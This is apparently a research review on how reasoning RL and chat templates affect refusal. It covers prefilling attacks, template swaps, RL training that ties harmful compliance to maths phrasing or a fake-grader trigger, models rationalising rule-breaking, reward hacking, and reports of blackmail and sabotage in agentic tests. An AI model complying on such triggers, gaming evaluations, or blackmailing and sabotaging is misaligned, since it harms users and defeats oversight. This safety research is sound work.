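In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) measured something more like the problem-solving voice that the hypothesis describes. They extracted vectors for eight problem-solving roles: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter. They then projected the activation onto all eight vectors at every token of the chain of thought, rather than averaging over the answer. They did this for one chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and three reasoning models, on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects.

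In the activations, the interpreter was strongest at the start and the arbiter, which commits to an answer, was strongest at the end. The explorer was almost absent from the text of the chat model's answers but prominent in the middle of the reasoning models' answers. However, the explorer direction was active in all four models, and the contrast between chat and reasoning models was much smaller in the activations than in the text. The way a model writes may therefore change a lot while its internal roles change little.

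This result needs caution because the role vectors are not very specific. Herrmann and colleagues had another model label each paragraph with a role. The activations matched those labels better than a simple frequency ranking in only two of the four models. The role vectors were not clearly better than random directions at predicting whether an answer would be correct. The eight roles overlapped heavily, particularly in the reasoning models. Steering towards the apparently useful roles at particular points raised accuracy slightly in three models but cut it from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning.

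The study included no harmful questions, and its reasoning models were finished releases rather than checkpoints from before and after RL. It therefore provides little evidence about refusal, but it gives reason not to infer a new persona from phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively".

### Measurements before and after RL

Moskvoretskii and colleagues could separate the effect of RLVR from that of earlier training because OLMo-3-7B's Instruct line has a checkpoint after each stage: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR. They steered every checkpoint with vectors from pretraining for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) and calculated

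steering effect = trait score with steering − trait score without it.

Supervised fine-tuning reduced the effect only for impoliteness. Preference training reduced the effects for evil and sycophancy, and RLVR reduced them only slightly further. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis that RLVR weakens the model's assistant persona, since a weaker persona should make the model easier to push towards evil.

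However, the measurement shows how a model responds to steering, not where its activations were beforehand. Suppose two checkpoints each score 2 out of 100 for evil without steering, and the same amount of steering raises one to 40 and the other to 10. The second is harder to steer, but the two may have started at the same point along the evil direction or at quite different ones. RLVR also came last, after preference training had already weakened the effect of steering, so there was less room for a further drop. The Instruct line consists of ordinary chat assistants, so these results may not carry over to a model that undergoes long reasoning RL.

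*Capsule Lens* (2026) comes closer to a pure case of reasoning RL, but it measures mathematical concepts instead of personas. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 500 grade-school problems, using a reward for correct answers and a bonus for format, and tracked how the activations for 18 concepts were arranged at five layers. Most arrangements barely changed, but a few changed markedly at particular layers. For example, the arrangement for minutes as a unit of time contracted. Accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 53.6%, so longer or more effective training might change the arrangements more.

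These two studies are the only ones in the following table that isolate RL.

| Study | Model | Training examined | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and Bach | s1.1-7B | Supervised, about 1,000 examples | Compliance at the end of the prompt | Much higher than in the parent |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 chat models, 3B and 7B | Supervised, 10,000 examples | Shift along a refusal direction | Away from refusal in 7B, mixed in 3B |
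| Yan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | None: thinking on or off | Signals for harm and refusal | Harm stays clear, refusal blurs during thinking |
| Herrmann and colleagues | One chat model, three reasoning models | No before-and-after comparison | Eight problem-solving roles | Models differ less than their text does |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | Supervised, bad advice | Assistant-related features | Lower after training |
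| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B Instruct | RLVR after preference training | Response to steering | Marginally weaker |
| *Capsule Lens* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL on maths | Arrangement of maths concepts | Few changes |

There is some behavioural evidence that RL makes a model's voice less flexible. *PerMix-RLVR* reports that persona prompts affect RLVR-trained models less than other models on tasks with checkable answers, and that one RLVR-trained model was less convincing when playing a kindergartener. The comparison is between different model families, so RLVR may not be the cause. Even if RLVR does make a model's voice more fixed, that voice could still be an assistant's.

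According to the paper, RL favours whichever style produces correct answers more often. Suppose a model writes 80% of its answers conversationally and gets half of them right, and writes 20% like a textbook and gets 80% of those right. With a very weak KL penalty, the ideal policy keeps the correct answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. The textbook share then rises modestly, from 20% to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.40), or about 29%. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues saw models switch almost entirely to one format, so actual training can change style much more than this formula implies.

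### The missing Assistant Axis comparison

Searches up to October 2026 found no study that projects a model's activations onto the Assistant Axis before and after task-only RL. Lu and colleagues suggest using persona directions to track the effects of training data, but leave this to future work. The claim that reasoning RL moves a model away from its assistant persona has therefore not been tested with the measure best suited to it.

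The closest comparison is *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), which measures shifts along the axis after models were trained to give advice. For its main measure, the paper runs answers from both the original and the trained model through the original model, and reports the shift in standard deviations of the projections of the original model's answers.

By this measure, one supervised version shifted by only −0.06 from the assistant end, while other supervised versions shifted by about −0.5. When the activations came from the trained model instead, the first version's shift was about −0.63, so the size of the apparent change depended on which model's activations the researchers used. The study also includes versions trained with GRPO, but they were trained on advice, so they don't test the effect of a maths reward.

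For reasoning RL, the choice of which model to run on the text would help separate a change of wording from a change of persona. If the original chat model is run on answers from before and after RL, any difference in its activations comes from the text. Running the models from before and after RL on the same text, in the same template, tests whether RL has changed the model's internal persona, because any difference then comes from the weights. This second comparison should use harmful requests as well as everyday ones, and the researchers would also need refusal rates from the same checkpoints.

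## Template-swap experiments

Because a persona is hard to measure, it is easier to study how refusal changes with the template. A researcher can put the same harmful request to a model in two templates, or train a model in one template and test it in another. Such template swaps support the claim that refusal depends on the chat context. However, they also show that training on harmless data lowers refusal in the chat template most when the training uses that same template, which fits the context-shift hypothesis less well. So far, the experiments that vary the training template have used supervised training, not RL.

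### Maths training under five templates

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) began this line of work in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat to imitate the worked solutions in GSM8K, training a separate version in each of five templates and testing every version in all five.

- Plain text leaves out the markers that tell Llama 2 where a user's instruction begins and ends.
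- Plain text with Alpaca wording adds a standard introduction from Alpaca, an instruction dataset.
- Chat puts the markers around the request.
- Chat with Alpaca wording puts the markers around both the introduction and the request.
- Chat with a safety prompt adds Meta's recommended instruction to be helpful, respectful and honest while staying safe.

The harmful requests came from DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct requests in four categories where fine-tuned models often fail. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The table shows the rate of harmful answers under each of the three chat templates, averaged over three training runs for each fine-tuned version.

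| Training template | Tested in chat | Tested in chat with Alpaca wording | Tested in chat with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Plain text | 7.8% | 9.4% | 0.4% |
| Plain text with Alpaca wording | 4.9% | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| Chat | 11.0% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Chat with Alpaca wording | 8.1% | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Chat with safety prompt | 6.8% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

In every column, the version trained in that template has the highest rate. The same was true of the plain-text test, where the rate rose from 11.8% before fine-tuning to 40.1% after plain-text training. Training in another template also did some damage. Chat training raised the plain-text rate to 34.1%, so much of its effect carried over to a template it never used.

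The context-shift hypothesis predicts that training in one template protects refusal in another, but this helps a developer only if the new skill carries over to the deployed template. Plain-text training came fairly close to achieving both. It raised maths accuracy in the chat template from 20.3% to 31.9%, compared with 33.4% for chat training. This was about 89% of chat training's accuracy gain, with about 62% of its rise in harmful answers. Other pairs of templates did worse. Training in chat with Alpaca wording lowered accuracy in the ordinary chat template to 15.6% and still nearly tripled the harmful-answer rate there.

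Lyu and colleagues advise developers to fine-tune without a safety prompt and then add one when they deploy the model, which they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". When tested with the safety prompt, the chat-trained version gave harmful answers to 1.1% of requests and had a maths accuracy of 30.0%. The version trained with the safety prompt had a maths accuracy of 33.5% but gave harmful answers to 18.1% of requests.

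The second version probably refused less because it was trained on thousands of maths problems that came after the safety prompt, always followed by a solution, and so learned to answer after that prompt. A safety prompt makes almost any model more cautious, but this effect can't explain the gap because both versions had the same prompt during the test. Refusal was still noticeably lower when the second version was tested with a different safety prompt, so the damage also extends to similar contexts.

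The advice also worked for GPT-3.5 Turbo, though one pass over GSM8K in the chat template lowered the model's harmful-answer rate in that template, from 27.3% to 22.8%. Training with the safety prompt raised the rate with that prompt from 0.8% to 27.0%. When the model received the safety prompt only in the test, the rate was 4.5%.

Maths training may be mild in this respect. In a single run on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, chat training raised Llama 2's rate in the chat template from 2.8% to 36.3%. Adding the safety prompt at test time lowered it to 2.5%.

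Lyu and colleagues also tested whether refusal depends on the form of the request itself. They had GPT-4 write 100 requests that start like a GSM8K problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving. In the chat template, the original model gave harmful answers to 4% of them and the chat-trained version to 22%. Adding about 2,500 harmful requests paired with safe replies to the training data nearly eliminated harmful answers on DirectHarm4 (0.3%), but the rate on the maths-like requests was still 14%. This weaker recovery on maths-like requests would be expected under the context-shift hypothesis, but the test is narrow because all 100 requests are variations on one harmful task.

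### Distillation in chat and plain text

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, asked whether the training template matters in distillation too. They used an older form of distillation than the one behind models like R1-Distill-Llama-70B. A small student model learns partly from reference answers and partly by matching the probabilities that a larger teacher gives to each possible next token:

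loss = 0.5 × loss on the reference answers + 0.5 × divergence from the teacher.

The student models were Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, chat models that already refused many harmful requests. Each was trained on about 11,400 harmless instructions from the Dolly dataset, formatted either in the model's own chat template or as plain text. The main tests used the chat template, as most deployed models do.

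Chat training raised harmful-answer rates more than plain-text training for every student. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests in 44 categories, Gemma's rate rose by 35.3 points after chat training and 3.1 points after plain-text training. On HarmBench, Qwen's rate rose by 13.1 points after chat training and 0.1 points after plain-text training, while Llama's rose by 27.6 and 17.6 points, respectively.

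Budathoki and colleagues also tested the students in plain text, so the results cover every combination of training and test template. The table shows the change in harmful-answer rate, in percentage points, relative to the original student tested in the same template.

| Student and benchmark | Plain-text training, chat test | Plain-text training, plain-text test | Chat training, chat test | Chat training, plain-text test |
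|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | +0.6 | +15.5 | +4.1 | +19.2 |
| Llama, HarmBench | +17.6 | −2.1 | +27.6 | +7.1 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | +3.1 | +21.1 | +35.3 | +51.6 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | +2.7 | +17.1 | +8.0 | +9.8 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | −1.4 | +12.7 | +4.7 | +9.2 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | +0.1 | +4.5 | +13.1 | +4.6 |

Except for Llama on HarmBench, plain-text training lowered refusal mostly in plain text and little in chat. This is close to displaced refusal, since a developer could recover most of the lost refusal by returning the model to its chat template. Chat training lowered refusal in both templates, which is weakened refusal. Lyu and colleagues' figures for Llama 2 show a similar asymmetry. Plain-text training raised the harmful-answer rate by 28 points in plain text and 5 in chat, while chat training raised it by 22 points in plain text and 8 in chat. One possible reason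 is that refusal in plain text was weaker to begin with, so almost any further training disrupts it.

Llama's 17.6-point rise on HarmBench after plain-text training may be specific to one version of the loss. When Budathoki and colleagues measured the divergence from the teacher in two other ways, the plain-text version gave harmful answers to about 12.5% of requests, almost the same as the original student's 12.2%. The chat version still gave harmful answers to about 26.5%.

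#### How much of the protection is just less learning

Plain-text training may protect refusal in the chat template partly because the model learns less that it can use in that template. Budathoki and colleagues measured usefulness with ROUGE-L, which scores how closely an answer's wording follows a reference answer. When tested with the chat template, Gemma gained 7.8 points from training with that template and 1.3 from plain-text training. Qwen gained 6.5 and 1.5 points respectively, and Llama gained 9.2 and 4.9.

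They reject this explanation because one Llama version was less useful than another but gave more harmful answers. But the two versions differ in training method as well as template, and the comparison uses a result from ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Those results are not reliable enough to rely on. Some appear as fractions in a column of percentages, and one figure for Gemma on SORRY-Bench is 28.71 in one table and 17.80 in another.

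The runs with mixed templates are better evidence. When half of the training examples used the chat template, Gemma scored 29.6 for usefulness, almost the same as with chat examples alone (30.2). Its harmful-answer rate on SORRY-Bench was 38.9%, compared with 51.4% for chat examples alone. Mixing templates therefore gave some protection even though the model learned about as much. The protection was far from complete, because the original rate was 16.0%.

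#### The teacher's template

The large losses also depend on the teacher's template. In further runs with Llama and Gemma, Budathoki and colleagues gave the teacher and the student different templates. Harmful-answer rates rose by 1.2 to 2.3 points when only the student used the chat template, and changed by less than a point when only the teacher did. When both used it, the rates rose by 35.3 points for Gemma and 27.6 points for Llama.

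Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but their figures better support the idea that the templates have to match, since the student's template alone made a difference of only a point or two. They don't report how useful the students with mismatched templates became, so those students may have learned less overall.

#### Activations in the chat template

For each student, Budathoki and colleagues found the direction in activation space that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its similarity to the original direction was between 0.97 and 0.99 after plain-text training, but only between 0.53 and 0.75 after chat training. They interpreted the lower similarity after chat training as a change in how the model represents refusal.

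However, the harmless prompts came from Dolly, the dataset on which the students trained. If chat training changed a student's activations on Dolly instructions, the direction would rotate even if the student's activations on harmful requests stayed the same. The measurement therefore shows that chat training has a larger effect inside the chat template, as expected, but not that it changes refusal specifically.

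#### Consequences for reasoning RL

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that training on harmless data in the chat template overwrites the link between the template's role markers and refusal. If so, refusal depends on context, as the hypothesis claims. But these results count against the idea that the deployed model is harmed by the unfamiliarity of the training template, because plain-text training should then have lowered refusal in chat more than chat training did.

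The content of the training data matters much as the template does. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that training on harmless data weakens a model's resistance to jailbreaks more when the data resemble the original safety data.

If reasoning RL works the same way, a developer could train a chat model in something like the R1-Zero template, deploy it in the chat template, and keep most of its refusals. Using the same template for both would not give this protection, even if it were the new problem-solving template, where refusal may have been poor before RL.

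However, RL may have a smaller effect. The supervised models imitated answers from a dataset or a teacher, so they learned a new writing style along with any new skill. In RL, a model learns from its own answers, and Huan and colleagues found that its predictions change much less than in supervised training. Budathoki and colleagues also did not test maths, code or reasoning data, and Lyu and colleagues' maths training used short worked solutions, not long chains of thought.

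### The template's effect on an unchanged model

Swapping chat templates at test time, with the weights fixed, is a simpler way to find out how far refusal depends on the template. Budathoki and colleagues did this with the student models before distillation, removing different parts of the template and measuring harmful answers on HarmBench.

| Model | Full chat template | Boundary markers removed | Role markers removed | Plain-text template | Request alone |
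|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.4% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 33.9% | 32.1% |

All three models gave more harmful answers whenever part of the template was missing. This is direct evidence for the third link in the context-shift hypothesis, because only the template changed. Qwen gave more harmful answers with a damaged template than with none, so an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar markers may be especially disruptive.

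Most refusals persisted when plain text replaced the chat template, though compliance rose by 6 points for Gemma, 16 for Qwen and 23 for Llama. Yong and Bach found that supervised reasoning training raised compliance from under 5% to at least 60%. The requests and judges differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a change of template alone seems too weak to explain a rise that large. Much of the rest would have to come from a change of voice, a long chain of thought, or training that weakened refusal itself.

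*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for this dependence. A chat template places fixed text between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply. The paper reports that in many chat models, safety decisions rely too heavily on information the model gathers there. This would explain why removing the markers makes refusal less reliable. It might also explain why harmless chat training does so much damage, since every training example passes through the same region and ends in a helpful answer.

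Leong and colleagues find that making safety decisions less dependent on the template region is a promising defence against jailbreaks. It might also help models keep refusing when the template changes, although that would need a separate test. The dependence is also a security problem. *ChatBug*, by Jiang, Xu and colleagues, identifies a common vulnerability that chat templates create in models with safety training.

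### Reopening the assistant's turn

If the chat template helps trigger refusal, putting part of it back should restore refusal in a model that has started to comply. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Any-Depth Alignment* by inserting into the middle of an answer the markers that open an assistant's turn.

1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the system makes a temporary copy of the unfinished answer.
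2. It adds the assistant markers to the end of the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens.
3. If those tokens contain a refusal, the system stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original answer continues.

The researchers tested the method with prefilling attacks, using harmful opening text from a GPT model they had trained to comply. After 500 tokens of this text, Gemma-2-9b-it refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four benchmarks without the markers, and in 79% to 94% with them. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens without the markers, but more than 95% of the time with them, even after 500 tokens.

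This is a cleaner intervention than a "Safety Monitor" persona because the markers contain no instruction to be careful. The markers also did not make Gemma refuse everything. It refused none of the maths problems in two benchmarks and 6.2% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest.

The result shows that a model can start refusing again without any change to its weights, but not that the assistant persona has returned. The markers also start a new turn, and chat models learn to refuse in the first few tokens of a turn. The model may therefore be refusing only because it is back where its refusals usually occur.

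Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations to find where harmfulness is represented. A probe that read the inserted assistant markers could distinguish harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy in every model family. Probes that read the latest word of the answer did consistently worse, and those that read a generic token such as a line break did much worse. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning on Alpaca, a defence based on the marker probe still stopped more than 99% of harmful answers from Gemma that began with a 100-token prefill.

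The one model in the study distilled from DeepSeek-R1 is the most relevant to reasoning training. Inserting the markers restored refusal less well in this model than in the others, but the probe detected harm almost every time. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning models recognise harm without refusing. It also suggests that supervised reasoning training may weaken refusal as well as displace it, so restoring the chat markers may not be enough.

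The method may partly explain the result, though. A reasoning model often starts a new turn by thinking, so it may not reach a refusal within 20 tokens. This model was also trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so the result doesn't show what RL would do.

### Thinking and non-thinking modes

Some models can turn long thinking on or off, which allows another template swap without changing the weights. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared the two modes of Qwen3-8B on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions in seven categories of harm. A reward model scored the responses from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer ones. On questions about deception, Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 with thinking off and 0.71 with thinking on.

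Yan and colleagues found a similar difference in Qwen3-4B, so it doesn't seem to be specific to one model or judge. But the difference is weak evidence for the context-shift hypothesis, because turning thinking on changes several things at once. The template no longer supplies an empty thinking block, the output has a new format, and the model writes at length about the request before it answers. This last change could lower refusal even if the persona stayed the same.

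The score may also depend on whether the judge reads the thinking. In Jia and colleagues' test of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the thinking and answer together scored lower than the answer alone. A model that considers a harmful plan at length might therefore score poorly even if it then refuses to help the user.

The comparison also doesn't show what RL contributed. Qwen3's developers trained it to work in both thinking and non-thinking modes, and the two modes may have received different amounts of safety training. A better test of voice would compare an answer written like a textbook solution, with no thinking block, with an ordinary chat answer to the same request.

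### The missing two-by-two test

No swap described so far varies the template used for reasoning RL. A fairly simple experiment could do this. Researchers would make two copies of a chat model that refuses reliably, then train one with maths RL in its ordinary chat template and the other with the same RL in a plain problem-solving template. They would test both copies in both templates on the same harmful requests. They would also need the original model's refusal rate in each template.

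The table shows invented refusal rates under three possible outcomes. In the first, refusal is displaced, so it falls only where both RL and the test use the new template. In the second, refusal weakens equally everywhere. In the third, RL has the same effects as the supervised training in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues and by Budathoki and colleagues.

| RL template | Test template | Before RL | Displaced refusal | Weakened refusal | Same pattern as supervised training |
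|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | Chat | 95% | 95% | 65% | 90% |
| Problem-solving | Problem-solving | 85% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Chat | Chat | 95% | 95% | 65% | 65% |
| Chat | Problem-solving | 85% | 85% | 55% | 55% |

For the copy trained in the problem-solving template, one subtraction separates displaced from weakened refusal:

extra fall = fall in the problem-solving template − fall in the chat template.

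If refusal is displaced, the extra fall is (85 − 55) − (95 − 95) = 30 points. If it is weakened equally everywhere, the extra fall is (85 − 55) − (95 − 65) = 0 points.

The copy trained in chat shows whether the damage requires a new template. If its refusals in chat also fall, the new template can't be the cause. A change of persona still could be, because RL can change a model's voice without changing the text around the request. The researchers would therefore need to measure the persona of both copies.

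The experiment would need enough RL to make the model much better at maths, since the chat models in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* never improved that much. It should also report maths accuracy for every combination of templates, because a mismatched template can reduce accuracy to zero, as Liu and colleagues found with one base model. If the copy trained in the problem-solving template refused well in chat but was no better at maths there, its refusals might have survived only because the training hadn't changed its behaviour in the chat template.

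A brief search in October 2026 found no study that has run this experiment with reasoning RL. The nearest, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, covers one of the four combinations, using the same bare template for its maths RL and its safety tests. It didn't test safety in the chat template, so we can't tell whether refusal there fell by more, by less or not at all.

The gap may exist partly because RL researchers usually have good reason to keep the template fixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), for example, uses the same prompt in training and testing so that the checker can find the boxed answer. This makes sense for scoring maths, but a refusal test has no boxed answer to find, and adding a second template would take little extra work once the models are trained.

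Experiments that deliberately use RL to tie compliance to a maths format can test whether RL can make refusal depend on context this way, but not whether a task-only reward would do so by itself.

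## Experiments in which RL ties compliance to one format

RL can teach a model to refuse a harmful request in one phrasing and answer it in another. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, showed this by rewarding a model for answering harmful requests only when they were phrased as maths problems. The model stopped refusing requests phrased that way but kept refusing requests in plain words, a nearly pure case of displaced refusal. However, ordinary reasoning RL neither trains on harmful requests nor rewards compliance with them, and most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed those rewards.

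### Rewarding answers in one phrasing

The model was gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI that already refuses harmful requests. Each training step used 64 prompts, with 16 answers to each. Half of the prompts came from 16 harmful requests, each written once in plain words and once as a maths problem. The rest were borderline requests and everyday chat, also written both ways.

A judge model scored how fully each answer delivered what the user wanted, giving 1 for a complete answer and about 0.1 for a flat refusal. For harmful requests in plain words, the researchers reversed the sign, so a complete answer received −1 and a refusal about −0.1. The reward for refusing was therefore about 0.9 higher than for complying when the request was in plain words, and about 0.9 lower when it was phrased as maths. The tilt formula for RLVR predicts a loss of refusal in the maths phrasing,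 because the harmful requests are now among the training prompts and answering them earns a higher reward.

The researchers tested the model on the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, which it had not seen in training. Another judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for the harm it would enable, and an average of 3 or more counted as harmful. A score of 3 means a serious non-violent crime or harm to identifiable people, so the rates aren't comparable with those of Yong and Bach, who counted even vague help.

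Before this training, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to none of the plain requests and 8% of the maths versions. After 60 steps, the rate on the maths versions was 82%. The rate also rose somewhat on requests phrased as programming tasks, the phrasing most similar to the maths versions, but barely on fictional scenes, requests that began with "Hypothetically", or plain requests.

Khursheed and colleagues changed the wording of users' requests and found direct evidence that RL can make refusal depend on it. The context-shift hypothesis is about the format and voice of the model's own answers, though, and they didn't test whether the model would comply with a plain request if it had to answer in the style of a maths textbook.

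### A trigger with no head start

The 8% starting rate gave RL some harmful answers to reinforce. To test whether RL needed them, Khursheed and colleagues repeated the training with a different trigger, an opening paragraph in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders. Before training, gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to StrongREJECT requests with this paragraph. After 150 steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the paragraph and under 1% of requests without it.

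Midway through the run, however, the model was also giving harmful answers to up to a third of the requests without the paragraph. It seems to have learned to comply fairly generally before it learned when compliance was rewarded. The penalty for answering harmful requests without the paragraph probably taught it to distinguish the two cases. Ordinary reasoning RL has no such penalty to keep a habit of answering in maths from spreading to chat.

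The paragraph is also a less arbitrary trigger than a random phrase. In 94% of the harmful answers, the model's reasoning included the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to comply, and in 22% it mentioned that the conversation might be a test. Paraphrases of the paragraph also worked, but versions stating that the message was not from a grader worked less well. The model had learned something about who was asking as well as what the prompt looked like. These results come from a single training run.

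### What a trained character changed

If refusal is part of a model's persona, strengthening that persona might protect it. Khursheed and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a more definite character before rewarding harmful answers. They wrote a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses. They included the last two because the original model didn't have those preferences, which makes it easy to see whether the training worked.

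They wrote three versions of the constitution. The first states the rules without a reason, the second says the model should follow them because the constitution assigns them, and the third derives the other rules from loyalty to America. For each version, they trained the model on invented documents about its character, then on answers that followed the constitution, and finally with RL in which a judge rewarded answers that followed it. The resulting models gave harmful answers to at most 1.4% of the requests phrased as maths.

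The table shows the harmful-answer rate on maths-phrased requests. Ranges cover different constitutions and starting points.

| Model | Reward on the other prompts | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Helpfulness | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained | Helpfulness | At most 1.4% | 51–71% | 85–91% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Following the constitution | 8% | 67% | Not run |
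| Character-trained | Following the constitution | At most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Character training slowed the loss of refusal but didn't stop it. Halfway through, the character-trained models' average compliance rate was 60%, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-20b, but by the end the rates were about the same. Rewarding adherence to the constitution on the other prompts slowed the loss further, though average compliance still reached 65%.

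The rule against harm doesn't seem to explain the delay. A model trained on a constitution without that rule reached 58.7% after 60 steps, within the range of the average rates for the three full constitutions. A likelier reason is that character training left fewer harmful answers for RL to reinforce. If every request had an 8% chance of a harmful answer, a batch of 16 answers would contain at least one 74% of the time, compared with 15% of the time if the chance were 1%. Consistent with this explanation, the model without the harm rule also started below 1%. The grader experiment shows that a low starting rate only delays the process.

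In another experiment, the constitution judge scored only the prompts in plain words, and the helpfulness judge scored the maths versions. For two of the three constitutions, the harmful-answer rate stayed close to the rate without any constitution reward. With the constitution that assigns its rules, it was much lower, at 25–31% after 60 steps. Good behaviour rewarded in one phrasing therefore carried over to the other with only one constitution. Each constitution went through character training only once, so its text may not explain the difference.

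### Two ways of reasoning towards a harmful answer

The models' reasoning is relevant to the idea that they adopt a problem-solving voice in which they never consider refusing. After 120 training steps, a judge read the reasoning before each harmful answer. In only 24% of these cases did gpt-oss-20b without character training describe the request as harmful or question whether to answer. It often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem. For one request, it reasoned that the plain version was disallowed and refused, but immediately began planning a solution to the maths version.

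That is close to what the context-shift hypothesis describes. The character-trained models gave harmful answers about as often, but they behaved differently. In about 86% of cases, they called the request harmful or asked whether to answer. In 92% of cases, they argued that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b after the same RL. One called a shiv "just a small weapon". Another cited its fifth rule, against serious harm, and concluded that a non-violent crime didn't break it.

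These models kept their character in some sense, since they still cited its rules. Most of them also still preferred the listed cheeses, and they lied barely more often than before on a test of honesty under pressure. A model can evidently lose refusal in one format without losing its trained persona, at least judging by its words and choices. The researchers didn't measure activations, so the internal persona may have changed more than this suggests.

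The excuses resemble the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found after supervised reasoning training. Here, though, the researchers rewarded the answers that followed the excuses. The judges never saw the reasoning, so RL could favour an excuse only because it led to a higher-reward answer.

#### Reminding the models of their rules

If the maths phrasing only kept the models from recalling their constitution, a reminder should restore refusal. Khursheed and colleagues tried two reminders after 60 steps. The first put the full constitution in the developer's instructions, with a request to consider it. The second started the model's reasoning with a sentence about checking the request against the constitution. For comparison, they also tried starting the reasoning with a sentence about restating the problem.

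The full constitution lowered the harmful-answer rate in all 12 trained models, and the opening sentence lowered it in 11, but most of the damage remained. The two opening sentences led to different outcomes in 677 of 3,458 request-model pairs. In 524 of these, the model refused only with the constitution sentence, and in the other 153 it refused only with the restating sentence. The constitution sentence therefore had a net gain of 371 refusals, or about 11% of all pairs.

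A model that can argue its way around a rule can do so even when reminded of it. However, this test covered only reminders about a constitution, not rephrasing the request in plain words, which did restore refusal almost completely.

### Safety training in chat and behaviour in agentic tasks

Safety training can also tie good behaviour to one format. After safety training in chats, a model may behave well there but badly in agentic tasks, where it acts through tools such as a code editor or an email account.

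*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, started much of this work. Its models learned reward hacking (passing a check without doing the task) and then misbehaved on unrelated tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model from that study was still misaligned in certain contexts after preference training.

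Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce the main effect with open models. The models learned to reward-hack, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 2.5% of a standard set of questions but framed a colleague in 65% of runs of another scenario, so relying on either test alone would have been misleading.

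Khursheed and colleagues tested more closely whether good behaviour rewarded in chat carries over. They trained models with RL on coding tasks that rewarded hacking, and added single-turn questions, about a quarter of the training text, on which a judge rewarded answers that followed the constitution, including its rule against gaming evaluations. For comparison, other runs added ordinary chat instead.

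On chat-like text tasks without tools, the two models trained with constitution questions hacked 26% and 24% of the time, compared with 37% for both models trained with ordinary chat. On coding tasks, they hacked at least as often as the models trained with ordinary chat. But the coding tasks still rewarded hacking, so the coding result reflects competition between the two rewards as well as how well the chat training transferred.

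#### Chat data at Anthropic

Anthropic found a similar problem in its own models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 used chats without tools. They think this largely explains why those models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional agentic tests. Anthropic's shorter version of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, describes a smaller training run in which safety training reduced such behaviour only slightly and stopped helping early.

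The researchers then added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of the chat-based RL tasks, without changing the users' requests. The tools were never useful for these requests, but the model still improved somewhat faster on the agentic tests. This suggests that the context around a harmful request affects how well safety training generalises, though the gain was small and the longer system prompts may account for part of it.

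Persona also affected behavior in a sabotage test, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model behaves worse when it detaches from its safety-trained character.

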